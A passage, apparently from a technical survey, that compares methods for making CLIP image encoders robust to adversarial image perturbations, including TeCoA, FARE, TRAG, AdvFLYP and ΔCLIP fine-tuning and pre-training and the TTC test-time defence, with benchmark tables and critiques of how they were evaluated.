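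The next table shows averages over 15 datasets, in percent, for models tuned on ImageNet at 1/255 and attacked at the same budget:

| Method | Clean | PGD-20 | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 56.9 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 37.0 |
| PMG-AFT | 59.2 | 41.7 | 40.6 | 40.1 |
| TGA-ZSR | 55.1 | 40.8 | 40.3 | 39.9 |
| AGFT | 61.4 | 46.6 | 43.1 | 42.8 |

AGFT's lead over PMG-AFT shrinks from 4.9 points under PGD to 2.7 under AutoAttack. A probable cause is that AGFT's image-text similarities differ less between classes. This has the same effect on the softmax as a higher temperature, so the cross-entropy gradient that PGD follows is spread over more of the wrong classes. C&W always targets the highest-scoring wrong class, and it lowers AGFT's accuracy by 3.5 points more than PGD does, but TeCoA's by only 0.9 points more.

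AGFT also copies the original model's mistakes, since it has no labels to correct them. Its clean accuracy on ImageNet is 60.11%, close to the original CLIP's 59.53% and below TeCoA's 63.50%. Accuracy below TeCoA's is reasonable if the aim is to do well on other datasets.

### How a fragile model can teach a robust one

PMG-AFT and AGFT both train an encoder (the student) to imitate the original CLIP (the teacher), which loses almost all its accuracy under attack. Fu and colleagues note that in earlier work on ordinary classifiers, non-robust teachers produced non-robust students, so it is puzzling that a non-robust teacher helps here.

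AGFT avoids the difficulty because its teacher classifies only clean images and so does not need to be robust. The student becomes robust by training on the attacks from the inner maximisation, and the teacher only has to provide sensible target predictions.

PMG-AFT's teacher, by contrast, classifies the attacked images. The teacher and student start training with identical weights, so an attack on one fools the other equally well, and many of the teacher's targets must be wrong at first. As their weights diverge, attacks on the student probably fool the teacher less often. This would fit the ablation, in which the teacher added little robustness.

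Fu and colleagues instead choose a teacher with a different architecture. As an earlier section described, small perturbations made against one CLIP encoder often fail against another. They call this "proxy adversarial robustness" and found it at larger perturbation budgets too. When they attacked a ViT-B/32 with ten-step PGD at 4/255 and 8/255, other CLIP encoders kept at least 75% of their clean accuracy on the resulting images. An ordinary ViT-B/16 can therefore supply a mostly correct target for an image that fools the ViT-B/32.

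Training the ViT-B/32 to match these targets on TinyImageNet raised robust accuracy to 38.06%, against 29.95% for PMG-AFT, but lowered clean accuracy from 55.18% to 52.31%. Fu and colleagues therefore split the training into two stages. In the first, the student learns slowly, and its target is the teacher's prediction for the clean image. The researchers keep a running average θ_warm of the weights from this stage. In the second, the student learns from the teacher's predictions on attacked images with a learning rate 1,000 times as high, and each pass over the data starts from a mixture:

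θ_start = 0.5 θ_previous + 0.5 θ_warm

The mixture pulls the weights back towards a model that still generalises well. The full method, HPT-GPD, reached 57.75% clean and 35.16% robust accuracy.

Using an adversarially fine-tuned teacher raised the student's robust accuracy on TinyImageNet from 31.30% to 51.88% but lowered it on all nine other datasets in the comparison. The teacher had overfitted to TinyImageNet, and the student inherited the overfitting. For zero-shot robustness, the teacher's ability to generalise seems to matter more than its robustness.

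The absolute level of robustness is much less certain. Under AutoAttack, HPT-GPD's accuracy fell from 35.16% to 11.43%. Fu and colleagues measured 5.58% for PMG-AFT in the same test, which is lower than HPT-GPD's result, but the PMG-AFT paper had reported 17.91%, which is higher, with the same budget, encoder and tuning dataset.

Fu and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack that followed the gradients of both the teacher and the student. Accuracy under this attack was 42.48%, higher than under the plain attack, and they took this as evidence of robustness. But only the student classifies images after training, so adding the teacher's gradient diverts the attack from the model it needs to fool. The higher accuracy shows only that this attack was weaker than the plain one.

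It is unknown why CLIP encoders resist attacks made against one another. Differences in architecture alone don't seem to explain it, since images made against two ordinary classifiers, a ResNet-20 and a VGG16, left other networks with 6% to 15% accuracy. Fu and colleagues suggest that training an image encoder and a text encoder together allows models to differ more from one another, but they have not tested this.

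### Attacking richer descriptions

All the methods so far describe a class by putting its name in a fixed template. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* argues that attacks against a single template are too narrow to train on. In a test on six animal classes, PGD lowered the similarity between every image and its template text. Only 64.8% of the images also became less similar to descriptions written by a language model, such as one that compares a platypus to a beaver with a duck's bill. The share was 28.6% when the descriptions were compared with separate crops of the image.

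These are percentages of images whose similarity to the right class fell, not of images whose label changed, so they don't show how often the attack fooled a classifier. Cropping also alters a perturbation computed for the whole image, which may partly explain the lowest figure.

The proposed method, SAFT, asks a language model what each class looks like and keeps the five descriptions closest to the class name in CLIP's text space. This filter removes invented details, such as wings on a dog, and without it robust accuracy was 1.7 points lower. PGD then attacks the average similarity to the five descriptions. Because the dot product is linear, if t₁ to t₅ are the description vectors and t̄ is their average,

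(1/5) Σₖ u · tₖ = u · t̄

The attack is therefore equivalent to an attack on a single text vector, the average of the five. SAFT changes the class embeddings used in training much as prompt averaging changes those used in classification, but with descriptions in place of templates. The rest of the loss comes from TGA-ZSR, so a comparison with TGA-ZSR isolates the effect of the descriptions. These are averages over 15 zero-shot datasets after tuning on TinyImageNet at 1/255, in percent:

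| Test | TGA-ZSR | SAFT |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 54.58 | 55.27 |
| PGD-100 | 31.50 | 35.35 |
| C&W | 29.94 | 37.45 |
| AutoAttack | 28.89 | 30.06 |

The gain is between four and eight points under the first two attacks but only 1.2 points under AutoAttack. SAFT's PGD result varied by about one point between training runs, so the AutoAttack gain could be due to chance. After one pass of tuning on ImageNet, PMG-AFT had the highest robust accuracy, but SAFT's clean accuracy was about eight points higher.

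### Protecting directions that no class name covers

Better descriptions still describe only the tuning classes. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* shows why matching predictions has the same limitation. If fine-tuning and an attack together move the image vector by a small d, then the divergence between the original and new predictions is approximately

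(1/2T²) Σ_{i<j} pᵢ pⱼ [ d · (wᵢ − wⱼ) ]²

where pᵢ is the original model's probability for class i. The penalty acts only along differences between class texts, and each pair counts in proportion to the product of its probabilities. For an image with probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, the three pairs have weights of 0.081, 0.009 and 0.0009. Two classes with a probability of one in a million each have a weight of 10⁻¹², so the difference between them is practically unprotected, although another task might depend on it.

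The paper's method, TRAG, looks for further directions in the text encoder itself. It takes the name of each ImageNet class and calculates how the text vector would move if the embeddings of its words changed slightly. The directions in which it moves most are taken as a guide to differences in meaning that the class list leaves out. If Jⱼ is the table of these rates of change for class j, whose name has nⱼ word pieces, the penalty matrix for that class is

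Wⱼ = (Jⱼ Jⱼᵀ / nⱼ)^(1/2)

TRAG averages the matrices with weights that depend on how well each class fits the image, rescales the average to get a matrix M, and adds the penalty dᵀMd to TeCoA's loss. Computing the matrices for 1,000 classes takes about six minutes. Even with the ten class names of CIFAR-10, TRAG had higher average clean and robust accuracy than the other methods compared.

Other recent methods are also designed to constrain more of the embedding space than individual class texts do. GLADIATOR adds noise to the image vectors during training and spreads them over more dimensions. Cui and colleagues used it as a baseline, and its average robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 was 41.91%, less than a percentage point below AGFT's. Two further methods from 2025 align whole subspaces of image and text vectors, or the region that an attack passes through, instead of single points.

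### The methods under one test

The TRAG paper has the most useful comparison so far, because it tests all the main methods with the two APGD attacks and leaves out PCAM. The researchers tuned a ViT-B/32 on ImageNet at 2/255 and attacked it at the same budget for 20 iterations per attack. Separating ImageNet from the other 15 datasets shows how much each method overfits. Each accuracy cell gives clean and robust accuracy in percent:

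| Method | ImageNet | 15 other datasets | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended CLIP | 61.9 / 0.3 | 65.9 / 0.4 | none |
| TeCoA | 55.7 / 23.3 | 48.8 / 26.5 | 4.1 |
| TGA-ZSR | 70.5 / 38.7 | 51.4 / 28.7 | 7.4 |
| PMG-AFT | 61.2 / 32.1 | 53.6 / 32.0 | 6.2 |
| AGFT | 59.9 / 32.8 | 56.1 / 33.7 | 4.6 |
| TRAG | 71.2 / 41.5 | 58.8 / 34.7 | 4.1 |

TGA-ZSR is second only to TRAG on ImageNet, but PMG-AFT and AGFT beat it on the other datasets. On those datasets, the methods that match the original model's predictions gain five to seven points of robust accuracy over TeCoA and have higher clean accuracy.

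All methods were tested the same way, but each baseline followed its own training recipe, and TRAG used five attack steps per image and a different optimiser from AGFT. When the researchers used plain prediction matching in TRAG's recipe, robust accuracy averaged 34.9% over all 16 datasets, higher than AGFT's 33.6% and only 0.2 points below TRAG's. The new penalty therefore adds little robustness. It mainly improves clean accuracy, which was 59.6% with TRAG and 54.8% with prediction matching.

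Fine-tuning can preserve a model's predictions even when it moves the image vectors. On clean images, AGFT typically moved the vectors about 45 degrees from the originals, compared with about 39 degrees for TeCoA. Yet under attack, AGFT preserved 45% of the original model's correct predictions, while TeCoA preserved 35%.

Encoder size mattered more than the choice of method. Replacing the ViT-B/32 with a ViT-L/14 raised average robust accuracy by 11 to 14 points for each of the five methods, while the best and worst methods on the smaller encoder were about nine points apart. Fine-grained tasks remained very difficult for the smaller encoder, and no method classified more than 5% of the attacked aircraft pictures correctly.

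## Adversarial training aimed at the embedding itself

Adversarial fine-tuning with class names protects the image vector mainly in the directions that separate those classes. FARE (Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings), which Schlarmann and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains the image encoder to give an attacked image the same vector that the original encoder gave the clean one. This training uses no text, so it doesn't depend on which classes a user later chooses.

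### Keeping the original vector

Write f₀(x) for the original encoder's output before normalisation and f_θ(x) for the output of the encoder in training. FARE minimises

L(θ) = Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖f_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ) − f₀(xᵢ)‖²

PGD searches for the perturbation that moves the image's vector furthest from its original position, so the attack needs no labels. The weight update then moves the vector back toward that position. The perturbation budget includes leaving the image unchanged, so a small loss also keeps the vectors of clean images close to their original positions.

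The original encoder supplies the target for each image, so FARE needs no labels and could train on any collection of images. Schlarmann and colleagues trained it on ImageNet to make the comparison with TeCoA fair.

They also prove that a small change in the image vector can cause only a small change in the classifier's scores. For any image x and any text t with text vector g(t),

|cos(f_θ(x), g(t)) − cos(f₀(x), g(t))| ≤ min( 2/‖f₀(x)‖, 2/‖f_θ(x)‖ ) · ‖f_θ(x) − f₀(x)‖

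By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the two cosines differ by at most the distance between the two normalised image vectors. To bound that distance, write a for f_θ(x) and b for f₀(x):

a/‖a‖ − b/‖b‖ = (a − b)/‖b‖ + a (1/‖a‖ − 1/‖b‖)

The first term on the right has length ‖a − b‖/‖b‖. The second has length |‖b‖ − ‖a‖|/‖b‖, which is no greater, because the lengths of two vectors cannot differ by more than the distance between them. The left side therefore has length at most 2‖a − b‖/‖b‖, and exchanging a and b gives the other bound.

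The proof does not require a and b to come from the same picture, so it also holds when a is the tuned encoder's vector for an attacked image and b is the original encoder's vector for the clean image. FARE minimises the distance between these two vectors.

The bound is too loose to guarantee labels in practice. Suppose f₀(x) has length 10 and the new vector lies 0.5 away. Each cosine can change by at most 0.1, so the true class's margin over a wrong class can shrink by up to 0.2. For an image with a margin of 0.03, the bound guarantees the label only if the new vector stays within 0.075 of the old one, and tuned encoders move their vectors much further than that.

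### Why length matters outside classification

Cosine similarity ignores the length of a vector. If fine-tuning doubled an image vector from (0.6, 0.8) to (1.2, 1.6), every class would keep its score. TeCoA's loss also uses cosines, so it does not penalise changes in length. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use the encoder's output without normalising it, and their other layers were trained on vectors of the original lengths. FARE's loss penalises changes in both length and direction.

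Schlarmann and colleagues measured the squared distance from the original CLIP's embedding of each clean image, using 500 ImageNet images, ViT-L/14 encoders and a 100-step attack at 4/255. Attacking the original CLIP moved the embeddings by 903.8 on average. For FARE trained at 4/255, the distance was 47.6 on clean images and 81.9 under attack. For TeCoA, it was 292.7 and 335.0, so most of the change came from fine-tuning rather than the attack.

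The tuned encoders can replace CLIP's original encoder inside LLaVA without further training. On clean COCO photographs, LLaVA's caption score was 115.5 with the original encoder, 102.4 with FARE and 88.3 with TeCoA. Under attack at 4/255, the scores were 3.1, 40.9 and 35.3, respectively. The targeted attack had made LLaVA output sentences the attacker chose in all 150 attempts with the original encoder, but it never succeeded at 4/255 with either tuned encoder.

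Embedding length is probably only part of why FARE does better in LLaVA. LLaVA reads the outputs for individual patches from the second-to-last layer, while FARE's loss covers only the final vector for the whole image. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* reports that TRAG, whose penalty uses normalised vectors, matches FARE's clean caption score on COCO (116.2 against 115.7). Keeping the vector close to its original direction may be enough to preserve most of what LLaVA uses.

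### FARE and TeCoA on the same datasets

The next table gives Schlarmann and colleagues' main results for the ViT-L/14, in percent. The first three columns of numbers are averages over the 13 zero-shot datasets.

| Encoder | Clean | Robust at 2/255 | Robust at 4/255 | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 74.9 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 | 80.2 | 37.3 |
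| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 | 74.2 | 16.6 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 | 75.2 | 44.3 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 | 70.4 | 33.3 |

When both methods train at 4/255, they are about equally robust on the zero-shot datasets, and FARE keeps seven more points of clean accuracy. TeCoA is clearly better on ImageNet, whose labels it was trained on. When trained at 2/255, it even classifies clean ImageNet images more accurately than the original CLIP.

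The table also shows a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Raising the perturbation budget in FARE's training from 2/255 to 4/255 lowered clean accuracy by 5.9 points. It raised robust accuracy by 11.9 points against attacks at 4/255, but by only 2.8 points against attacks at 2/255. A user who expects only the smaller attacks might therefore prefer the encoder trained at 2/255.

Comparing the methods at the same training perturbation budget understates FARE's advantage. FARE trained at 4/255 and TeCoA trained at 2/255 have similar clean accuracy (61.1% and 60.0%), but FARE is more robust by 2.3 points at 2/255 and 5.4 points at 4/255. Without PCAM, the tissue dataset on which fine-tuned models perform at chance, FARE still leads by 1.6 and 3.1 points.

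FARE's robustness falls faster than TeCoA's when the attack exceeds the training budget. With a ViT-B/32 trained at 1/255, FARE's clean accuracy fell only from 64.1% to 60.5%, and it was as robust as TeCoA to attacks at that budget. Against attacks at 4/255, however, FARE had 2.9% robust accuracy and TeCoA had 9.6%.

### Do all directions matter equally?

FARE's squared distance counts every direction of the embedding space equally. If d is the change in the normalised image vector, the normalised form of the penalty is

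‖d‖² = dᵀ I d

where I is the identity matrix. As the previous section explained, however, only movement along the differences between class texts can change a label. Critics of FARE argue that the encoder should resist most strongly in directions that carry meaning.

How much a movement of the image vector affects classification depends on its direction. In the TRAG paper's tests of a ViT-B/32 trained at 2/255, FARE's attacked vectors typically lay about 0.44 from the original clean ones. For two class texts with a similarity of 0.8, a movement of that length could change the lead of one class over the other by 0.28 in the worst direction, but would typically change it by only 0.012 in a random direction among the 512 dimensions.

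The same tests compared how far each method's vectors moved with how many of the original model's correct predictions survived attack. These are averages over 15 zero-shot datasets, with the angles calculated from the reported distances:

| Method | Angle from original, clean | Angle from original, attacked | Correct predictions kept under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FARE | 23° | 25° | 39.7 |
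| TRAG | 28° | 30° | 46.3 |
| TeCoA | 39° | 40° | 34.5 |
| AGFT | 46° | 46° | 45.0 |

FARE moved the vectors least but kept fewer correct predictions than TRAG or AGFT, so staying close to the original vectors does not guarantee a good classifier. The three methods below use text in different ways to determine which movements matter.

### Attacking the caption as well

Waseda and colleagues looked for the weakness in FARE's training attack. They attacked 10,000 ImageNet pictures with different aims and measured how similar the resulting vectors were to the original image, to its class text and to a detailed caption:

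| Aim of the attack | Similarity to the original image | To the class text | To the caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1.000 | 0.285 | 0.313 |
| Away from the class text (TeCoA) | 0.597 | 0.120 | 0.203 |
| Away from the original image (FARE) | 0.271 | 0.170 | 0.157 |
| Away from the caption | 0.576 | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Away from the image and the caption | 0.370 | 0.171 | 0.091 |

FARE's attack moved the image embedding furthest, but TeCoA's attack reduced its similarity to the class text more. This difference matters little against an undefended encoder, because a label-free attack already changes the predicted class of nearly every image. A partly robust encoder limits how far the embedding can move, so the attacker gains more from choosing the right direction.

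Their method, QT-AFT (Quality Text-guided Adversarial Fine-Tuning), uses the last attack in the table. A vision-language model, InternVL-2.5-8B, first describes each ImageNet picture in about 50 words, roughly the most that CLIP's text encoder can read. The loss adds a contrastive term to FARE's:

L = Σᵢ [ ‖f_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ) − f₀(xᵢ)‖² − λ log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) ) ], with λ = 10

Here sᵢⱼ is the similarity between attacked image i and caption j, divided by T. The attack raises both terms together, and the encoder's update lowers them.

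A ViT-B/16 trained and tested at 4/255 reached 25.8% robust accuracy and 51.6% clean accuracy over 16 zero-shot datasets, compared with 22.4% and 50.3% for FARE. Replacing the captions with class labels reduced robust accuracy to 23.3% and clean accuracy to 49.7%. Captions written by a smaller model gave 24.7% robust accuracy.

Waseda and colleagues then removed or shuffled words in the captions to see what helped. Robust accuracy was 24.3% without adjectives and adverbs, 23.2% without nouns, and 24.0% with the words in random order. They conclude that adjectives and adverbs contribute to robustness. But captions reduced to their nouns, which also contain no adjectives or adverbs, gave 25.6%, almost the same as full captions. Differences of about a point between these variants may be noise.

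Their most striking result came from removing nouns, which raised robust accuracy on DTD, the texture dataset, from 14.6% to 20.8%. They attribute this to DTD's class names, which describe textures with adjectives. The paper describes samples of 1,000 images, but every DTD score for the QT-AFT variants matches a whole number of images out of 96. If only 96 images were tested, the increase was from 14 correctly classified images to 20, which could easily be due to chance.

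The gain over FARE was smaller when the TRAG paper retrained both methods on ImageNet. Across three sizes of vision transformer and perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 4/255, QT-AFT's robust accuracy was 0.3 to 0.9 points higher, and its clean accuracy ranged from a point lower to 0.3 points higher. In Waseda and colleagues' own test on the ViT-L/14, QT-AFT had higher clean accuracy (57.2% against 54.5%) but slightly lower robust accuracy (24.7% against 25.5%), although its robust accuracy was 0.8 points higher than FARE's when PCAM was left out. Detailed captions seem to help, but by less than the first comparison suggested.

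### Continuing CLIP's own training under attack

Captions of ImageNet pictures still describe only the kinds of things ImageNet contains. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the pictures too. Its method, AdvFLYP, resumes CLIP's original contrastive training with attacked images, using one million image-text pairs from LAION-400M, a public collection from the web.

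The loss is CLIP's contrastive loss from pre-training, except that the similarities come from attacked images:

sᵢⱼ = u_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ) · vⱼ / T

Here u_θ is the normalised output of the encoder being trained, and vⱼ is the vector of text j. The attack perturbs all 256 images in a batch together, because each image is also a negative example for the other texts. The text encoder stays frozen, and unfreezing it lowered both clean and robust accuracy.

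Web captions often describe their images poorly, and attacks based on them can distort the image vectors. The full version of AdvFLYP therefore adds two penalties. One keeps the vector u_θ(x + δ) close to both u_θ(x) and the original encoder's vector for the same attacked image. The other makes the same two comparisons between predicted probabilities, as PMG-AFT does.

Xing and colleagues trained a ViT-B/32 at 1/255 and tested it on 14 datasets. The averages are in percent:

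| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 51.4 | 32.2 |
| PMG-AFT | 54.3 | 33.9 |
| AdvFLYP without penalties | 54.3 | 34.9 |
| With the vector penalty | 57.5 | 35.0 |
| With the probability penalty | 53.9 | 37.4 |
| With both | 55.8 | 37.7 |

The vector penalty mainly preserved clean accuracy, and the probability penalty mainly improved robustness. This fits the argument about directions, since matching vectors keeps the whole embedding near its original position, while matching probabilities preserves the differences between texts.

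Further experiments suggest that the web data matter more than the contrastive loss. When Xing and colleagues used the contrastive loss on ImageNet with its class names, accuracy under AutoAttack was 31.2%, slightly below TeCoA's. Adding machine-written captions to ImageNet helped, but less than switching to web pairs. Using a million pairs instead of 100,000 also raised the full method's clean accuracy by 2.2 points, from 53.7%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack by 5.9 points, from 31.8%.

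Their comparison with FARE is less informative. FARE scored only 21.0% under AutoAttack at 1/255, though Schlarmann and colleagues had measured 38.0% for the same type of encoder on a similar set of datasets. The training attack may explain the difference, since Xing and colleagues describe using two steps during fine-tuning and Schlarmann and colleagues used ten. Two steps may be too few for FARE, because at the start of training the clean image's embedding already matches its target, so the gradient at that image is zero.

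The TRAG paper compared the methods after training them all on CC3M, a set of about three million captioned web images. With a ViT-B/16 at 2/255, AdvFLYP averaged 57.0% clean and 29.0% robust accuracy over 16 datasets, compared with 59.4% and 30.1% for FARE and 60.0% and 32.6% for QT-AFT. These results cast doubt on whether imitating CLIP's pre-training is in itself better than preserving CLIP's vectors.

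### Giving each direction its own weight

TRAG, from October 2026, keeps FARE's idea of limiting the movement of the vector, but replaces the identity matrix with the image-dependent matrix M from the previous section, which reflects how the text encoder responds to small changes in the class names:

L = L_TeCoA + λ dᵀ M d, with λ = 15

The diagonal entries of M sum to the number of dimensions, as they do in the identity matrix, so M redistributes a fixed total penalty among the directions.

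The rule for sharing out the penalty follows from a small optimisation problem. Suppose there are two directions in which the text vector's average squared changes are 9 and 1, and the penalty weights q₁ and q₂ must add up to 2. The paper measures the remaining risk to image-text similarities as

9/q₁ + 1/q₂

Equal weights of 1 give a risk of 10. Weights of 1.8 and 0.2, which are proportional to the squared changes, also give 10. The minimum risk is 8, at weights of 1.5 and 0.5, which are proportional to the square roots of the squared changes. TRAG therefore takes the square root of the matrix of squared changes for each class name.

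In the previous section's comparison at 2/255, TRAG averaged 58.8% clean and 34.7% robust accuracy on the 15 datasets other than ImageNet. FARE averaged 57.1% and 29.7%, and QT-AFT 56.1% and 30.2%. TRAG's lead in clean accuracy grows with the perturbation budget. At 4/255, its clean accuracy over all 16 datasets was 54.6%, while FARE's was 47.7%.

Most of TRAG's gain in robustness over FARE probably comes from changes other than its choice of directions. Across 16 datasets, TRAG averaged 59.6% clean and 35.1% robust accuracy, compared with 57.1% and 29.3% for FARE. With the identity matrix, which weights all directions equally, as FARE does, TRAG's training recipe still averaged 58.7% and 34.4%. The new matrix therefore accounts for less than one point of robust accuracy. About five points come from the other differences between the methods, including TRAG's use of TeCoA's loss on ImageNet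 labels.

A further test assigned each class name's matrix to a different class, which barely changed the averages (58.8% and 34.8%). The objection to FARE is correct in principle, but addressing it this way has had little effect so far. Combining a FARE-style penalty with a loss that uses labels has helped much more.

### Adversarial training from the start

All these methods start with an encoder that has no resistance to attack and tune it for a relatively short time. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) instead trained a new CLIP model, ΔCLIP, on attacked images from the beginning. They used DataComp-1B, a web collection of about a billion image-text pairs, with an equal mix of original and machine-written captions.

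They first trained the text encoder on clean data and then froze it. The image encoder learned from CLIP's contrastive loss on attacked images, together with a loss for generating captions. Training went through three stages:

| Stage | Image size | PGD steps | Budget | Training samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 × 112 | 2 | 4/255 | 5.12 billion |
| 2 | 224 × 224 | 3 | 4/255 | 512 million |
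| 3 | 336 × 336 | 4 | 8/255 | 128 million |

The longest stage was feasible because it used 112-by-112 images, which have a quarter as many pixels as 224-by-224 ones. The run still took about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod, a large cluster of Google's AI chips. It needed about 18 billion gradient computations, counting one for each attack step and each update, compared with 12.8 billion for the original CLIP and 28 million for FARE.

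Wang, Xie and colleagues tested the encoders with the same two APGD attacks that Schlarmann and colleagues had used. Each cell gives clean and robust accuracy at 4/255, in percent. The average covers nine datasets, which do not include ImageNet or ImageNet-A:

| Dataset | OpenAI's CLIP (ViT-L/14, 336 pixels) | FARE (ViT-L/14) | ΔCLIP (ViT-H/14, 336 pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 / 0 | 70.8 / 35.4 | 74.8 / 60.0 |
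| ImageNet-A | 77.5 / 0 | 23.7 / 2.6 | 46.1 / 21.6 |
| StanfordCars | 79.4 / 0 | 63.8 / 12.7 | 91.7 / 88.0 |
| FGVCAircraft | 33.3 / 0 | 22.0 / 2.4 | 40.3 / 30.4 |
| Flowers102 | 78.2 / 0 | 58.0 / 12.2 | 77.0 / 66.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9 / 0 | 76.3 / 27.2 | 95.1 / 68.0 |
| EuroSAT | 61.4 / 0 | 18.2 / 11.1 | 37.8 / 5.0 |
| Average of nine | 72.7 / 0 | 56.6 / 23.8 | 73.0 / 56.3 |

ΔCLIP's average clean accuracy matches that of OpenAI's model, and its average robust accuracy is more than twice FARE's. On StanfordCars, it classified 88.0% of attacked images correctly, about seven times as many as FARE. Identifying car and aircraft models had been among the hardest tasks for the fine-tuned encoders. ΔCLIP was less robust than FARE only on satellite images.

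### Data, scale or method?

Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that fine-tuned models overfit to ImageNet because its images are not diverse enough. Their comparison can't confirm this, because ΔCLIP differs from FARE in encoder size, image resolution, data, captions, loss and amount of training. ΔCLIP's last training stage also used attacks at 8/255, while FARE's training used 4/255, the same budget as the test.

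Encoder size probably explains some of the difference. In the TRAG paper, replacing a ViT-B/16 with a ViT-L/14 raised FARE's robust accuracy at 2/255 from 32.7% to 45.0%. ΔCLIP uses a still larger ViT-H/14, but another 12.3-point gain would account for less than half of its 32-point average lead.

The training data clearly affect accuracy on clean pictures of cars. OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14, trained on LAION-400M without adversarial training, scored 89.6% on StanfordCars, while OpenAI's model of the same size scored 77.9%. Better recognition alone can't explain ΔCLIP's robustness on cars, because ΔCLIP kept 96% of its clean accuracy under attack, while FARE kept only 20%.

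The amount of adversarial training on varied images is a more likely cause. FARE processed 2.6 million images during tuning, counting repeats, and ΔCLIP processed 5.8 billion. AdvFLYP's gains from ten times as much web data also support this explanation, though it started with far less data.

A modest amount of web data does not seem to be enough to improve robustness. When the TRAG paper switched from ImageNet to CC3M with the same ViT-B/16, average robust accuracy fell for six of the seven methods, including FARE (from 32.7% to 30.1%) and TRAG (from 39.1% to 35.1%). The average somewhat favours tuning on ImageNet, since it includes ImageNet and two of its variants. Still, the result makes it unlikely that ΔCLIP's lead comes from data variety alone.

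Two experiments would help separate the causes. One would tune a standard ViT-H/14 with FARE on a large sample of DataComp-1B. The other would train a ViT-L/14 adversarially from the start on the same data at 4/255.

### Is the loss of clean accuracy inherent?

When the data and training recipe are fixed, increasing robustness usually lowers clean accuracy. FARE and TeCoA both lost about six points of clean accuracy when the perturbation budget used in training doubled from 2/255 to 4/255. Raising TRAG's λ increases clean accuracy and lowers robust accuracy. The trade-off also persists after adversarial pre-training. Wang, Xie and colleagues put ΔCLIP into LLaVA and trained the combined system further on images attacked at 8/255. This extra training lowered its caption score on clean COCO photographs from 120.1 to 108.6.

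But changing the training recipe or adding data can improve both clean and robust accuracy. TRAG had higher accuracy than TeCoA on both measures at every budget tested, even though both methods trained on ImageNet, and AdvFLYP improved on both with a larger set of web pairs. Robustness therefore does not inherently require the 12-point fall in clean accuracy from CLIP to FARE at 4/255. Much of that fall seems to come from brief tuning on a narrow set of images.

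ΔCLIP is the strongest evidence for this view, but it does not show that a model can be made robust without losing clean accuracy. Its clean accuracy matches that of a smaller model trained on different data. A standard ViT-H/14 trained on DataComp-1B for as long might do better, and the difference between that model and ΔCLIP would be the accuracy lost to adversarial training. Wang, Xie and colleagues did not include such a model in their comparison.

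Some of the loss of clean accuracy may also depend on the task. Despite its much larger and more varied training set, ΔCLIP scored 37.8% on clean satellite images, compared with 62.3% for the OpenCLIP model. Satellite classes such as types of crop may differ mainly in faint textures. If a change of 4/255 can erase or imitate such a texture, an encoder that doesn't respond to the change also can't use some of the evidence for the right class.

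## Defences applied when the image is classified

A test-time defence alters the image, the prompt or the embedding when the image is classified, and leaves the encoder's weights unchanged. It needs no training, and if it can distinguish attacked images from clean ones, it can leave the clean ones almost untouched. Adversarial fine-tuning changes how the encoder treats every image, although most images are never attacked. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* reports that, on average across 16 datasets, one test-time defence lowered CLIP's clean accuracy from 61.5% to 59.8%, whereas fine-tuning with TeCoA lowered it to 40.3%. Reported robustness is often very high as well, but most of the figures come from attacks that did not take the defence into account.

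### Counterattacking a suspiciously stable image

The defence in that comparison was test-time counterattack (TTC), which the paper calls the first test-time defence for CLIP. It relies on an odd property of attacked images. Add a little random noise n to an image x and measure how far its vector moves relative to its length:

τ = ‖f(x + n) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

Under random noise of 1/255 or 4/255, the vectors of attacked images moved less than those of clean images, which the paper calls false stability. It argues that PGD has already pushed the pixels along the directions to which the encoder responds most, and that random noise has almost no component along those directions. The argument is loose, because random noise added to a clean image also has almost no component along them, but later work has reproduced the measurement.

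TTC uses τ to decide whether to act:

1. Add uniform noise of up to 4/255 and compute τ.
2. If τ is at least 0.2, treat the image as clean and classify the noisy version.
3. Otherwise, run PGD for N steps to find a change δ of up to 4/255 that maximises ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖.
4. Add a weighted average of the perturbations from all the steps to the image, and classify the result.

In the third step, the defender uses a label-free attack to move the vector away from where the attacker left it. The weights in the fourth step grow as e²ⁱ, where i is the iteration number. With two iterations (N = 2), the initial noise has a weight of 1.6%, the first iteration 11.7% and the second 86.7%.

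The next table shows averages, in percent, over 16 datasets for a ViT-B/32 under ten-step PGD. TTC used two steps against the smaller attack and five against the larger. The defence in the third row averages the predictions for nine flipped and cropped views of the image.

| Defence | Clean, two steps | Attacked at 1/255 | Clean, five steps | Attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.51 | 2.70 | 61.51 | 0.09 |
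| Random noise of 4/255 | 61.61 | 3.86 | 61.61 | 0.06 |
| Nine views | 61.79 | 33.28 | 61.79 | 7.79 |
| TTC | 59.75 | 39.17 | 55.99 | 20.63 |

The attacker in these tests knew CLIP's weights but ignored the defence.

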